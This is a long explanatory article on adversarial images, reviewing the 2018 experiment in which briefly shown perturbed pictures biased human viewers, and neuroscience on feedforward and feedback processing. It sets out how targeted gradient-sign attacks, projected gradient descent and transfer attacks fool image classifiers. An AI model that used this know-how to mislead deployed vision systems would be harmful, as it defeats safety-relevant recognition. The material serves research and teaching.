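# Brief exposure and adversarial images in human and machine vision

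## Adversarial images and how vision is tested in milliseconds

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a computer program for naming the contents of pictures gives the wrong name. These programs are artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths, or weights, come from training on many labelled photographs. A network may label a photograph of an elephant correctly, then label it a clock with high confidence after an attacker adds a faint computed speckle. People see an elephant in both versions, and if they notice the speckle, they tend to take it for a fault in the image.

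Networks of this kind are also among the best models of how primates recognise objects, since activity in their deeper layers predicts neural activity in the monkey visual cortex. The mismatch therefore puzzles neuroscientists as well as engineers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, pointed out that if the brain resists such changes, engineers know that resistance is possible and can look for the mechanism. They also found that people who saw altered pictures for about 70 milliseconds were more likely to make the networks' mistakes. Much of the later debate is about what that finding means.

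Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered image, and they assume that a small alteration doesn't change the image's true class. They reject two common definitions of adversarial images, that humans see them correctly or that nobody can see their alterations, because under either one nobody could make an adversarial image for a human.

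The idea of adversarial inputs is older than modern neural networks. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently worked out how to compute these inputs efficiently, and Szegedy's group named them adversarial examples.

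### How a perturbation is computed

A digital picture is a list of numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier turns that list into a probability for each of its classes. An adversarial perturbation is a second list of the same length, which an attacker adds to the first.

Training an image classifier and attacking one both use the gradient of a loss. The loss is typically minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to a chosen label, so it is large when that probability is small. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall with a tiny change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the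 picture would make the wrong answer more likely.

In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. Elsayed and colleagues started from the clean picture, $X^0 = X$, and repeated two operations:

$$\tilde{X}^{n} = X^{n-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_X J(X^{n-1}\mid y_{\text{target}})\right)$$

$$X^{n} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\tilde{X}^{n},\,[X-\epsilon,\;X+\epsilon]\right)$$

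Here $J$ is the loss for the target label. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each colour value, so every value moves by the same small step $\alpha$. Clipping then keeps each value within $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, of its starting point. With their settings, a step of 2 and a budget of 32, a value that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit after sixteen rounds. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, so the correct label replaces the target and the step is added instead of subtracted to increase the loss.

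The attack works because it changes all the pixels at once, each in the direction that pushes the model toward an error, and the small effects of these changes add up.

### How large is a small change?

A budget needs a measure of size, and the experiments use two. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th colour value. Then

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

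The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures across all their values. Under an L2 budget, the attacker has to shrink the whole perturbation whenever it grows too long, rather than just clip each value. The general method of taking a gradient step and then returning to the permitted region is called projected gradient descent.

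Some research groups quote the L-infinity norm and others the L2 norm, so a conversion is useful. A picture 224 pixels square with three colours has 150,528 values. The L2 change is largest when every value changes by the full L-infinity budget, and it then equals that budget multiplied by the square root of 150,528, or about 388. For comparison, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical L2 distance between two pictures from ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most of these networks train, at about 130. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the budgets that recur in experiments on people convert as follows.

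| L-infinity budget (out of 255) | Largest possible L2 change | Share of the distance between two typical photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3 | 2% |
| 16 | about 24 | 19% |
| 32 | about 49 | 37% |

Converting in the other direction is imprecise because very different changes can have the same L2 norm. An L2 change of 30, spread evenly, shifts every value by about 20 out of 255. Turning 300 pixels from pure black to pure white and leaving the other 50,000 alone also gives an L2 change of 30. Neither norm measures how visible a change is. Elsayed and colleagues noticed, for instance, that their perturbations made use of dark regions, where a change of a given size can look larger.

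### Access, transfer and adversarial training

Computing the gradient for the update rule requires the model's weights. An attack that uses full knowledge of the system is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit images and see its answers. NIST describes black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to mislead an image classifier, so an attacker's lack of knowledge offers less protection than one might hope.

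An attacker can also fool a network without querying it, because perturbations transfer. A perturbation that misleads the network it was computed on will often mislead another network with a different design or different training pictures, and sometimes even a different type of program, such as a decision tree. Computing the perturbation against several networks at once makes it more likely to transfer to a new one. Transfer is the main reason to suspect that perturbations exploit something in the images themselves and not just the quirks of one network's weights.

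Experiments on people depend entirely on transfer, because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. The experimenter computes the perturbation on networks and then tests whether it affects viewers. A null result is hard to interpret because people may resist such perturbations, or the particular network used may have produced the wrong ones for them. For a fairer test, Gaziv and colleagues compared their human viewers with both the attacked network and a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start.

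Adversarial training is the best-known defence. At each step of training, the software perturbs pictures to mislead the current network, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies them correctly. Gaziv and colleagues used this method on ResNet50, a widely used design, at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, with seven to ten attack steps per picture. Training took about eight days on four high-end processors. A network trained this way is called a robustified network, while a standard network is trained only on ordinary images. Robustified networks are much harder to mislead with small changes, but according to NIST they are usually less accurate on clean pictures.

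### Forced choice, exposure time and masks

A researcher can read a network's probabilities directly and see one fall from 99 to 90 per cent, but a person gives only an answer. With time to look, people name nearly every ordinary photograph correctly, so a slight pull towards the wrong name would not show in their scores.

One remedy is forced choice, in which the viewer must pick one of a few answers, say cat or dog, and cannot reply "neither" or "a blotchy cat". Random guesses are right 50 per cent of the time with two answers and about 11 per cent with nine, so a bias of a few percentage points is detectable over enough trials. But the answer need not match what the viewer saw. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that people may answer "dog" more often for perturbed pictures of cats only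 because the perturbation made the pictures poorer examples of cats.

Experimenters can also shorten the exposure time, which is how long the picture stays on the screen. This is separate from the time allowed for answering. In the 2018 experiment, the picture lasted 63 or 71 milliseconds, but viewers had more than two seconds to press a button. The brain keeps processing a picture after it disappears, because the signals it set off are still travelling. To interrupt this processing, experimenters show a backward mask, a pattern such as a burst of random high-contrast blocks, in the same place straight after the picture.

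Elsayed and colleagues showed images briefly for two reasons. Brief exposure causes errors even on unaltered images, which leaves room to detect small differences. It also limits the brain's use of feedback, making human vision more like a network that has none. Later discussions sometimes mention only the second reason. But an effect that appears only with a mask may also exist without one and be too small to measure when everyone scores close to 100 per cent.

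### The first 300 milliseconds of seeing

Signals from the eye reach the cortex at the back of the head, in an area called V1, then pass through other areas, including V2 and V4, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate pathway for recognising objects. The first pass through these areas is called the feedforward sweep. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, allows for up to ten stages between the retina and the high-level temporal cortex, at 10 to 20 milliseconds each, so most neurons have time to fire at most once. Recurrent processing consists of feedback from later areas to earlier ones and signals that neurons pass sideways within an area. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones. The networks in the 2018 experiment had no feedback connections.

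Counting from the moment the picture appears, the order of events is roughly this:

- **60 to 85 ms.** Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues (2026), in *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex*, show a participant whose V1 and V2 respond at about 60 ms and whose V4 region follows at about 85 ms. By about 70 ms, electrical recordings from the scalp begin to reveal which object a person is looking at, as Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) found in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*.
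- **About 100 ms.** Neurons in a monkey's IT respond selectively to objects.
- **100 to 120 ms.** Feedback begins to alter activity in V1 and V2.
- **140 to 150 ms.** Object-related responses begin in single neurons of the human temporal lobe, at a median of 138 ms in one region and 150 ms in another, according to *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*. Scalp recordings now differ according to whether the picture contains what the viewer is searching for.
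- **175 to 300 ms.** Xie and colleagues find two later phases of recurrent processing in an object-selective region at the side of the brain, around 175 and 300 ms.

These figures come from different methods and pictures, and timing varies between people. Among Schönemann and colleagues' 45 participants, the returning activity peaked between just under 100 and about 150 ms. The stages also overlap a good deal. *Non-invasive mapping of the temporal processing hierarchy in the human visual cortex* (Eickhoff, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in five people, the middle half of V1's contribution ran from 89 to 199 ms and the middle half of later areas' contribution ran from 151 to 258 ms.

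Signals from a mask follow the same route slightly behind those from the picture, and on VanRullen's account they never catch up with the earliest picture signals. He describes an experiment in which people had to react as fast as they could to the letter P. On some trials, a B or an R replaced the P after 26 ms. Viewers reported seeing only the second letter, yet for about 25 ms their earliest reactions were the same as if the P had stayed. Single-cell recordings also support this account. According to the review *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking*, masks suppress activity in V1 after about 100 ms and mostly spare earlier activity.

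Even so, masking is an imprecise way to block feedback. *Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei et al., 2019) lists three accounts of how masks work. In one, which involves no feedback, the mask's signals travel through a fast channel and overtake the picture's signals in a slower one. A mask that comes on 63 to 71 ms after the picture is also usually too late to block the first feedback, because its signals take another 60 to 70 ms to reach V1 and so arrive some 120 to 140 ms after the picture appeared. An exposure of about 70 ms therefore probably limits recurrent processing without eliminating it.

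### Three questions and four views

Discussions of adversarial images and human vision often conflate three questions: whether the perturbations affect people at all, whether they do so only when viewers have to hurry, and whether feedback is what protects people who can take their time.

The answer to the first question is yes if viewers lean reliably in the direction the network predicts and a control rules out mere damage to the picture as the cause. Answering the second requires varying the exposure time and using a task that could still detect a small effect when viewing is long. The third is harder because a longer look allows more than feedback, including eye movements. Elsayed and colleagues left two explanations open. People with more time may be more robust because of feedback and sideways signals, or they may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that networks without feedback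 fail to find.

Researchers have interpreted the evidence in four ways. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the brain's first pass is open to the same errors as a network, and that recurrent processing normally corrects them. Veerabadran and colleagues hold that perturbations carry faint statistical regularities of natural images, and that people and networks are both sensitive to these with or without time pressure, though networks give them far more weight. Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes computed on robustified networks mislead viewers at ordinary viewing times, which supports the view that the gap between people and networks comes from how a network was trained and not from how long people look. Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate a machine's wrong labels. In *What do adversarial images tell us about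 human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue that this agreement is weak and depends on which pictures and answers the experimenter offers.

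## The 2018 experiment on people who saw images for about 70 milliseconds

Much of the later argument goes back to one experiment in which 38 people responded by pressing buttons. Elsayed and colleagues, most of them at the research group Google Brain, reasoned that a perturbation that fools many different networks might exploit features that people use too. To make the perturbations more likely to work on people, they blurred the networks' input to resemble what the eye sends to the brain.

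### Making the images

The group attacked ten networks of six related designs at once. Five were publicly available, and the group trained the other five for the experiment. All ten had been trained on ImageNet, and they correctly labelled between 71 and 80 per cent of its test pictures, choosing from 1,000 labels.

Many of those labels are too specific for ordinary viewers ("Chesapeake Bay retriever", for example). The researchers merged some of them into six familiar classes and paired these off: cats with dogs, spiders with snakes, and broccoli with cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" was then the sum of its probabilities for all the dog breeds. To attack the ten networks at once, they combined the probabilities into one:

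$$P_{\text{ens}}(y\mid X)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\log P_k(y\mid X)\right)$$

Here $P_k(y\mid X)$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $y$ for picture $X$. The combined value is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A single low probability reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Suppose there were only two networks and two classes, and one network put the probability of "dog" at 0.9 and the other at 0.01. The ordinary average would be 0.46, but the combined value would be 0.23. After the attack, the researchers discarded every adversarial picture that failed to fool all ten networks.

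A network has the same resolution everywhere in a picture, but a person sees sharply only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field. Fine speckle near the picture's border could therefore fool the network and be invisible to the person. To account for this, the researchers put a blurring step in front of each network. For each point in the picture, this step computed the angle from the centre of gaze and removed any detail too fine for the eye to resolve at that angle, based on measurements from macaque monkeys. The gradient passed through this step, so the attack favoured changes that a viewer could see.

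It isn't clear that the blur mattered. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, wrote that the 2018 result had required modelling human vision in this way. The direct evidence at the time was one picture of a cat, which Elsayed and colleagues, in the preprint *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), thought looked less like a dog when they left the blur out. Veerabadran and colleagues later found that adding the blur gave no reliably strong increase in people's bias.

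The perturbation was large by the standards of the field. The most any pixel value could change was 32 out of 255, and the researchers scaled up any perturbation that fell short of that limit. They wanted viewers to be able to notice the change but still recognise the original object if they had time. They had also compressed the photographs' pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, so that adding a perturbation would not push any value past pure black or pure white. A change of 32 is 13 per cent of the full range but 18 per cent of the compressed one.

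### Why there were four conditions

| Condition | Example of what the viewer saw | Budget | Could the viewer answer correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| image | An unaltered photograph of a cat | none | Yes |
| adv | The cat, perturbed towards "dog" | 32 | Yes |
| flip | The cat, with the same perturbation upside down | 32 | Yes |
| false | An aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" | 40 | No |

People make mistakes even on unaltered photographs when they see them this briefly, so those photographs provide a baseline. A higher error rate on the adversarial images would not be enough to show that the adversarial pattern itself misled people, because almost any added noise makes a picture harder to recognize.

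The flip condition controls for the possibility that the perturbation causes errors only by degrading the image. Turning the perturbation upside down keeps its strength and texture but moves its parts away from the areas of the photograph they were meant for. Looking through their images, Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the attack tended to break up an object's outline, sharpen edges or create new ones, and alter textures. They didn't test these patterns in a controlled way, but most of them depend on the perturbation lining up with the picture.

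Flipping almost completely removes the attack's effect on networks. The researchers had held back two networks for testing, one of which had trained partly on adversarial images. In the slides *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues report that these two networks correctly named 96 to 100 per cent of the clean pictures, depending on the pair, 85 to 95 per cent of the flipped ones, and 6 to 17 per cent of the adversarial ones. Their wrong answers were not always the targeted one. For broccoli and cabbage, one network gave the targeted name 57 per cent of the time and the right name 13 per cent of the time, so in nearly a third of cases it chose something outside the pair, which human viewers could not do.

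Veerabadran and colleagues raise the objection that an aligned perturbation might cover exactly the features that tell a cat from a dog, while the flipped one lands on the background. People would then make more mistakes on adv than on flip because they could see less of the cat, not because anything in the picture looked like a dog.

The false condition avoids this problem by showing an image that belongs to neither of the classes the viewer can choose. For example, a viewer who has to answer "cat" or "dog" sees an aeroplane. Both answers are wrong, so the researchers can only measure how often people choose the class that the attack targeted. If the perturbation has no effect on people, they should choose the targeted class half the time, because the researchers perturbed equal numbers of images toward each class.

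A referee of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues suggested that cats and dogs may look alike when seen so briefly. That would explain a high overall error rate, but not why people make more errors when the perturbation is the right way up, or why they answer "dog" more often for a perturbed aeroplane when "dog" is the target.

The researchers' selection of the false pictures, which had to fool at least seven of the ten networks, leaves a smaller loophole. A photograph of a fox might pass that test more easily with "dog" as the target than with "cat", and people would lean towards "dog" for a fox anyway. The examples in the slides show each picture perturbed in both directions, which would close the loophole if the whole set was made that way.

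### What the viewers did

The participants came from the researchers' own institute but had no part in their projects. Each sat 61 cm from a fast monitor in a dim room and looked at a cross for half a second to a second. This mattered because the blur was designed for people looking at the centre. The picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten masks, which were high-contrast random patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each. A separate test with a light sensor found that exposures were within 4 milliseconds of the intended times. Viewers could press one of two buttons from the moment the picture appeared until 2.2 or 2.5 seconds after the last mask.

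Each session used only one pair of classes. Thirty-five people took part in the cat and dog sessions, 24 in the spider and snake sessions, and 32 in the broccoli and cabbage sessions. Most people did more than one pair, and each person completed between 140 and 950 trials. The researchers removed photographs with large green lawns from the cat and dog images, because almost all of them showed dogs and viewers could have answered "dog" from the colour alone.

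A referee wondered whether people might have pressed the wrong button by accident, since the button for each class changed at random between sessions. Elsayed and colleagues had put labels beside the buttons and started each session with practice trials. Such mistakes should also be about equally common in every condition.

### More mistakes when the right answer was available

People were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the clean ones, and less accurate than on the flipped ones. Elsayed and colleagues give these counts:

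| Pair | People | Less accurate on adv than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adv than on flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column matters most. For the two animal pairs, its results are weaker than those in the column before it, so some of the harm seems to come from the speckle itself. The majorities in the last column are also modest. If each person were equally likely to do worse on either kind of picture, a split at least as uneven as 22 of 35 would occur about one time in six, and one at least as uneven as 16 of 24 about one time in seven. Only the vegetable result, 23 of 32, would be rare, at about one time in fifty.

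Counting how many participants showed a difference ignores how large each difference was. When the researchers averaged over all trials, they found a difference between adv and flip with a p-value below 0.001 for pets and for vegetables. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. For spiders and snakes, the p-value was 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

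The 2018 paper charts the average accuracies but doesn't state them in its text, so the size of the effect comes from a later analysis by Veerabadran and colleagues. Their Experiment 1 is a reanalysis of the 2018 experiment, not a replication with new participants, as their note on data availability shows. It had 38 participants, and 35, 24 and 32 of them were tested on the three pairs.

That analysis pools the three pairs and compares adv with flip. The error rate was higher for adv by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval; $t(91)=4.46$, $p<0.001$). Cohen's $d$, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.66. The test was one-tailed, so it could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. The 91 results (35 plus 24 plus 32) came from only 38 people, so they weren't independent.

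An effect of this size is unlikely to be an artefact of a few odd trials, but it is tiny next to the effect on the machines. In the same comparison, the two test networks were between 72 and 89 percentage points less accurate on adv images than on flip images. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that even hurried people are much more robust than the networks.

### Choosing between two wrong answers

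The false condition gives better evidence that the perturbation shifts people's choices in a particular direction. In all three pairs, viewers chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. Elsayed and colleagues again show this result in a chart without giving percentages in the text, and the 2023 analysis leaves the false condition out. That is a pity, because it bears directly on Veerabadran and colleagues' worry that people may only be seeing a poorer picture of the true class.

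In the false condition, people answered fastest for spiders and snakes, where the bias was strongest, and slowest for vegetables, where it was weakest. The paper reports a correlation of −1 between response time and bias, but this was calculated from three points, one for each pair.

A finer analysis divided the false trials for each of the three pairs into thirds by response time, giving nine groups. The bias towards the targeted class was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. The slides give p-values of 0.05, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31 for the four groups in which the bias was not significant.

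People who answered slowly may have seen very little and guessed, rather than used the extra time to correct a first impression. Everyone saw the picture for the same 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by the same masks, and guesses fall evenly on the two buttons. A significant bias in one group and a non-significant one in another also don't establish that the two groups differ. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people answered faster because a successful perturbation made them more confident, which is closer to the guessing account.

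The other conditions complicate that reading, because when the right answer was available, people tended to take longer over adversarial pictures than over clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were significant. The researchers suggested that in an adversarial picture of a cat, the cat competes with the traces of a dog and people hesitate, whereas in a perturbed aeroplane nothing competes with the traces of a dog. This explanation fits both results, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results.

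### How thin the evidence for recovery was

The best-known claim about the experiment is that its images fool people under time pressure but not people without a time limit. Elsayed and colleagues make this claim and base their remarks about feedback on it. Later work has repeated the claim as a finding. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) credits the 2018 paper with showing that small perturbations generally don't affect people who have enough time, then reports that common attacks do fool people.

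The measured evidence concerns one picture, a spider perturbed towards "snake". Six people saw it briefly in the experiment, and four answered "snake". In a later email survey, none of the 13 respondents called it a snake.

If we ignore how the picture was chosen, the drop from four in six to none in 13 is unlikely to be luck. But the researchers presented it as an example of a picture that people often got wrong, and a picture chosen for its high error rate will usually have a lower one when someone tests it again. The numbers also don't show that the perturbation caused the brief errors. One of the four people who saw the clean spider briefly also answered "snake". If the perturbation did nothing, a gap at least as large as the one between one in four and four in six would still occur about a quarter of the time.

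For the rest of the images, the researchers invite readers to look at the printed examples and see that the objects haven't changed. Most readers will probably agree that a perturbed cat still looks like a cat, but this doesn't show that the perturbation has stopped affecting them. A viewer could find the cat slightly more dog-like than before and still answer "cat" every time. The researchers' preprint includes a cat that they thought looked like a dog even after a long look, though they had picked it because it already resembled one and did not use it in the experiment.

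The argument is also somewhat circular, because unhurried human judgement is both the evidence that people recover and the standard for what the picture really shows. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard.

A controlled test would have shown the same pictures to similar viewers for, say, 70, 200 and 1,000 milliseconds, with and without masks. A referee for Elsayed and colleagues asked how people would do with more or less time, but the published paper doesn't include that comparison. The 63 and 71 millisecond sessions are too close together to provide it. The only long exposures in the laboratory were in the practice trials, where the researchers also told people whether they were right. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version with cats and dogs and still found a small difference between the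 adv and flip conditions.

### The two explanations

Elsayed and colleagues took the difference between viewers with limited time and viewers with more time as a sign that feedback and lateral signals matter. They left open two explanations, which have very different consequences for engineers.

One explanation is that feedback connections in the brain make people more robust to adversarial images when they have time to look. If so, engineers could try to copy this defence by adding feedback to their networks.

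The second possibility is that people with time to look are still highly vulnerable, but to different images. A perturbation computed on a purely feedforward network exploits weaknesses in feedforward processing. Once the viewer's brain has time to use feedback, its processing would differ too much from the network's for the perturbation to transfer. People would then seem more robust than they are because no model of the brain is good enough to compute the perturbations that would fool them. Adding feedback to a network might likewise only change which perturbations fool it.

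The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because every perturbation in it came from a feedforward network. A further experiment could compute perturbations on networks with feedback and show the resulting images to people with no time limit. If the second explanation is right, some of those images should mislead people even after a long look.

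## The view that feedback in the brain corrects a fooled first pass

Elsayed and colleagues left two explanations open. The first is that a perturbation can mislead the brain's first pass over a picture, but later signals usually correct the mistake before the viewer answers. A good deal of brain research supports this view indirectly.

The argument has four steps:

1. On its first pass through the visual areas, the brain works much like a network without feedback, so the two probably share weaknesses.
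2. A mask soon after the picture cuts off most of what would follow that first pass.
3. Viewers need the later processing to recognise difficult pictures, but not easy ones.
4. Adversarial pictures are difficult in this sense, so they should mislead viewers when a mask has cut off their later processing and have little effect on everyone else.

Experiments bear directly on the first three steps. The fourth is an inference.

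### How far the first pass resembles a network

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) recorded from 424 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys as they viewed pictures for 100 milliseconds each. They then used the activity inside AlexNet, an eight-layer network without feedback that is often used as a baseline in comparisons with the brain, to predict those responses. Between 90 and 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared, AlexNet accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation that any model could explain. For responses from about 150 milliseconds onward, the figure fell below 20 per cent. The measure corrects for noise in the recordings, so noisier late activity can't explain the drop.

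People show a similar pattern. *Beyond core object recognition* recorded the magnetic fields around the heads of 15 people and compared the signals with AlexNet and with a network that has sideways connections within its layers. With 60 per cent of an object hidden, the two networks matched the brain signals about equally well between 80 and 150 milliseconds. Between 151 and 300 milliseconds, only the network with sideways connections explained any of the signal that the other did not.

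So AlexNet is a better model of the first pass than of later processing. It's still a rough model, since it leaves more than half of the explainable variation in the monkeys' early responses unexplained. The comparison also used ordinary and partly hidden objects, and two systems that agree on a thousand photographs may still respond quite differently to a perturbation.

### What an early mask changes

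To find out what a mask removes, Xie and colleagues showed people the same 24 photographs of everyday objects with an early mask and with a late one. Each photograph appeared for 17 milliseconds. The mask, a 200-millisecond run of scrambled textures, started either 17 or 600 milliseconds after the photograph disappeared. The longer delay gave the brain more than half a second to continue processing the photograph without interference. Thirty-one people did this while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG), which gives precise timing. Twenty-seven did it in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to show where in the brain the activity is.

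The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from the brain activity which of two photographs a person had just seen. They had paired photographs and masks at random, so the classifier could not use the mask to identify the photograph. For about the first 100 milliseconds, the classifier did equally well whether the mask was early or late. From 110 milliseconds it did better with the late mask, and the gap was widest at around 230 milliseconds. When the researchers trained the classifier on trials with one mask timing and tested it on trials with the other, it did much worse from about 120 milliseconds onwards. The early mask apparently changed the pattern of activity as well as weakening it.

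To see what kind of information the early mask removed, the researchers compared the scanner data with the layers of AlexNet. Its first layers respond to simple features such as edges, and its last layers represent something close to the names of objects. Activity in an object-selective region at the side of the brain was most like AlexNet's fourth layer with an early mask and most like its eighth and last layer with a late mask. The change was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the researchers found no such change in the first visual areas.

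This result fits the view rather well. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations mostly altered edges and textures, and later processing that favours whole objects might give those changes less weight. But AlexNet's last layer is also where a perturbation produces the wrong name, so brain activity that comes to resemble that layer more closely is not necessarily harder to fool. Xie and colleagues also did not link the changes in brain activity to what people recognised. When people chose between two pictures, they picked the right one about 79 per cent of the time after an early mask and 88 per cent after a late one, so the early mask left most of their ability to recognise the objects intact.

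Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, used pictures as masks for one another. They showed 17 people runs of 11 pictures with no gaps, at 17 or 34 milliseconds per picture, and asked whether a face had appeared. The middle picture was either a face or an object. For comparison, they showed the same faces and objects one at a time for half a second. They then worked out when the brain's magnetic signals best distinguished individual pictures, and when they best separated faces from objects:

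| Time per picture | Individual pictures most distinct | Faces and objects most distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms, shown alone | 121 ms | 136 ms |
| 34 ms, in a rapid run | 100 ms | 169 ms |
| 17 ms, in a rapid run | 96 ms | 197 ms |

When the pictures were shown faster, the signal that distinguished individual pictures peaked sooner, presumably because the next picture interrupted it, but the signal that separated faces from objects peaked later. If visual processing ran in only one direction, the category signal should have peaked at about the same time at every rate. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues conclude that the brain used feedback to work out the category, and needed more of it when the pictures went by too fast to see well.

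### Pictures that take the brain longer

The third step of the argument has the most evidence. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, asked 21 people to sort pictures into animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. Some pictures showed the whole object and others only random patches of it. Without a mask, people were right 59 per cent of the time when they could see a tenth of the object, while guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. A mask made them much worse at recognising partial objects, even when it came as late as 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but it made them worse at recognising whole objects only at the shortest delays.

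The researchers also had recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients who had looked at partial objects without masks. They showed 650 of those images, with masks, to 33 other people. Masks tended to impair recognition most for the images that the patients' brains had been slowest to respond to. The correlation was 0.37, so response time accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in the masks' effect. This result came from two electrodes, and only for the kind of object to which each responded most strongly. A single recording per image is noisy, so the true relationship could well be stronger.

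A similar delay occurs when objects are partly hidden behind something else. In *Beyond core object recognition*, the magnetic signals first revealed which object a person was looking at after 79 milliseconds when the object was in full view, and after 123 milliseconds when 60 per cent of it was hidden. The signals peaked at 139 milliseconds for objects in full view and at 199 milliseconds for hidden ones. A mask removed the late peak for hidden objects and made people worse at naming them. The mask had no significant effect when objects were in full view.

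Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tried a wider range of difficulties. They tested 231 people online and excluded 13 for low accuracy. Each person saw objects for 50 milliseconds and sorted them into eight categories, such as cat, bus and banana. The researchers altered the pictures in 16 ways. They put clutter behind the objects, covered them with blobs, deleted parts, showed them through holes in a screen, or scrambled the coarse or fine detail. A mask lowered accuracy in the eight conditions where people averaged below 90 per cent (p = 0.002). It had no significant effect in the other nine, which included the unaltered pictures (p = 0.2). People also answered more slowly in the conditions where masks lowered accuracy more (correlation 0.92).

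Maniquet and colleagues take this to confirm that the hard conditions depend on feedback. The comparison at 90 per cent is weak evidence, because scores near the ceiling hide small effects. The correlation with answering time is also doubtful evidence, because difficult pictures slow people down and make it easier for a mask to impair recognition, whatever the mask does in the brain.

The evidence closest to adversarial images comes from Kar and colleagues, because they chose their pictures by looking for a network's failures. They tested AlexNet, 88 people and two monkeys on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. On 266 of these, which they call challenge images, the monkeys did far better than AlexNet. On another 149, the control images, the monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on activity in the monkeys' IT, one for each 10-millisecond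 window, and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. This typically took 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

IT began to respond to both sets of pictures at almost the same moment, as did V4, the area before it, so a slow start does not explain the extra 30 milliseconds. When the researchers evened out brightness, contrast and similar properties, a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained. They estimated that 30 milliseconds is enough time for signals to pass through at least two more stages of processing.

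They also gave the monkeys a version of the test with masks. The monkeys did worse on challenge images, which defeat a network, than on control images at every exposure up to somewhat over 100 milliseconds. The gap was largest at 67 milliseconds and gone by 267. The 67-millisecond exposure is almost the same as the one at which Elsayed and colleagues found that adversarial images affected people.

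### Does a mask leave only the first pass?

These masking results all depend on what a mask does, and one objection is that a mask may cut short the feedforward signal itself. Neurons in IT keep firing for a while after a picture appears, and single-cell recordings in monkeys show that a mask shortens this firing. A system with no feedback that added up noisy evidence over time would also do worse if its input stopped early. It would lose most on faint or partly hidden objects, where it needs the most evidence. The feedback account and this feedforward account therefore both predict the finding that masks most impair recognition of difficult pictures.

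The other objection is that feedback starts too soon for a mask to block it. Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, point out that each visual area sends signals back to the one before it as soon as it responds, and these signals can take effect within about 10 milliseconds. Such short loops may already be running when IT first responds, at 80 to 100 milliseconds. In one masking experiment they describe, V1 activity changed between 100 and 120 milliseconds on the trials where people recognised the target, only about 11 milliseconds after the neighbouring areas had responded. Some feedback evidently reached V1 despite the mask.

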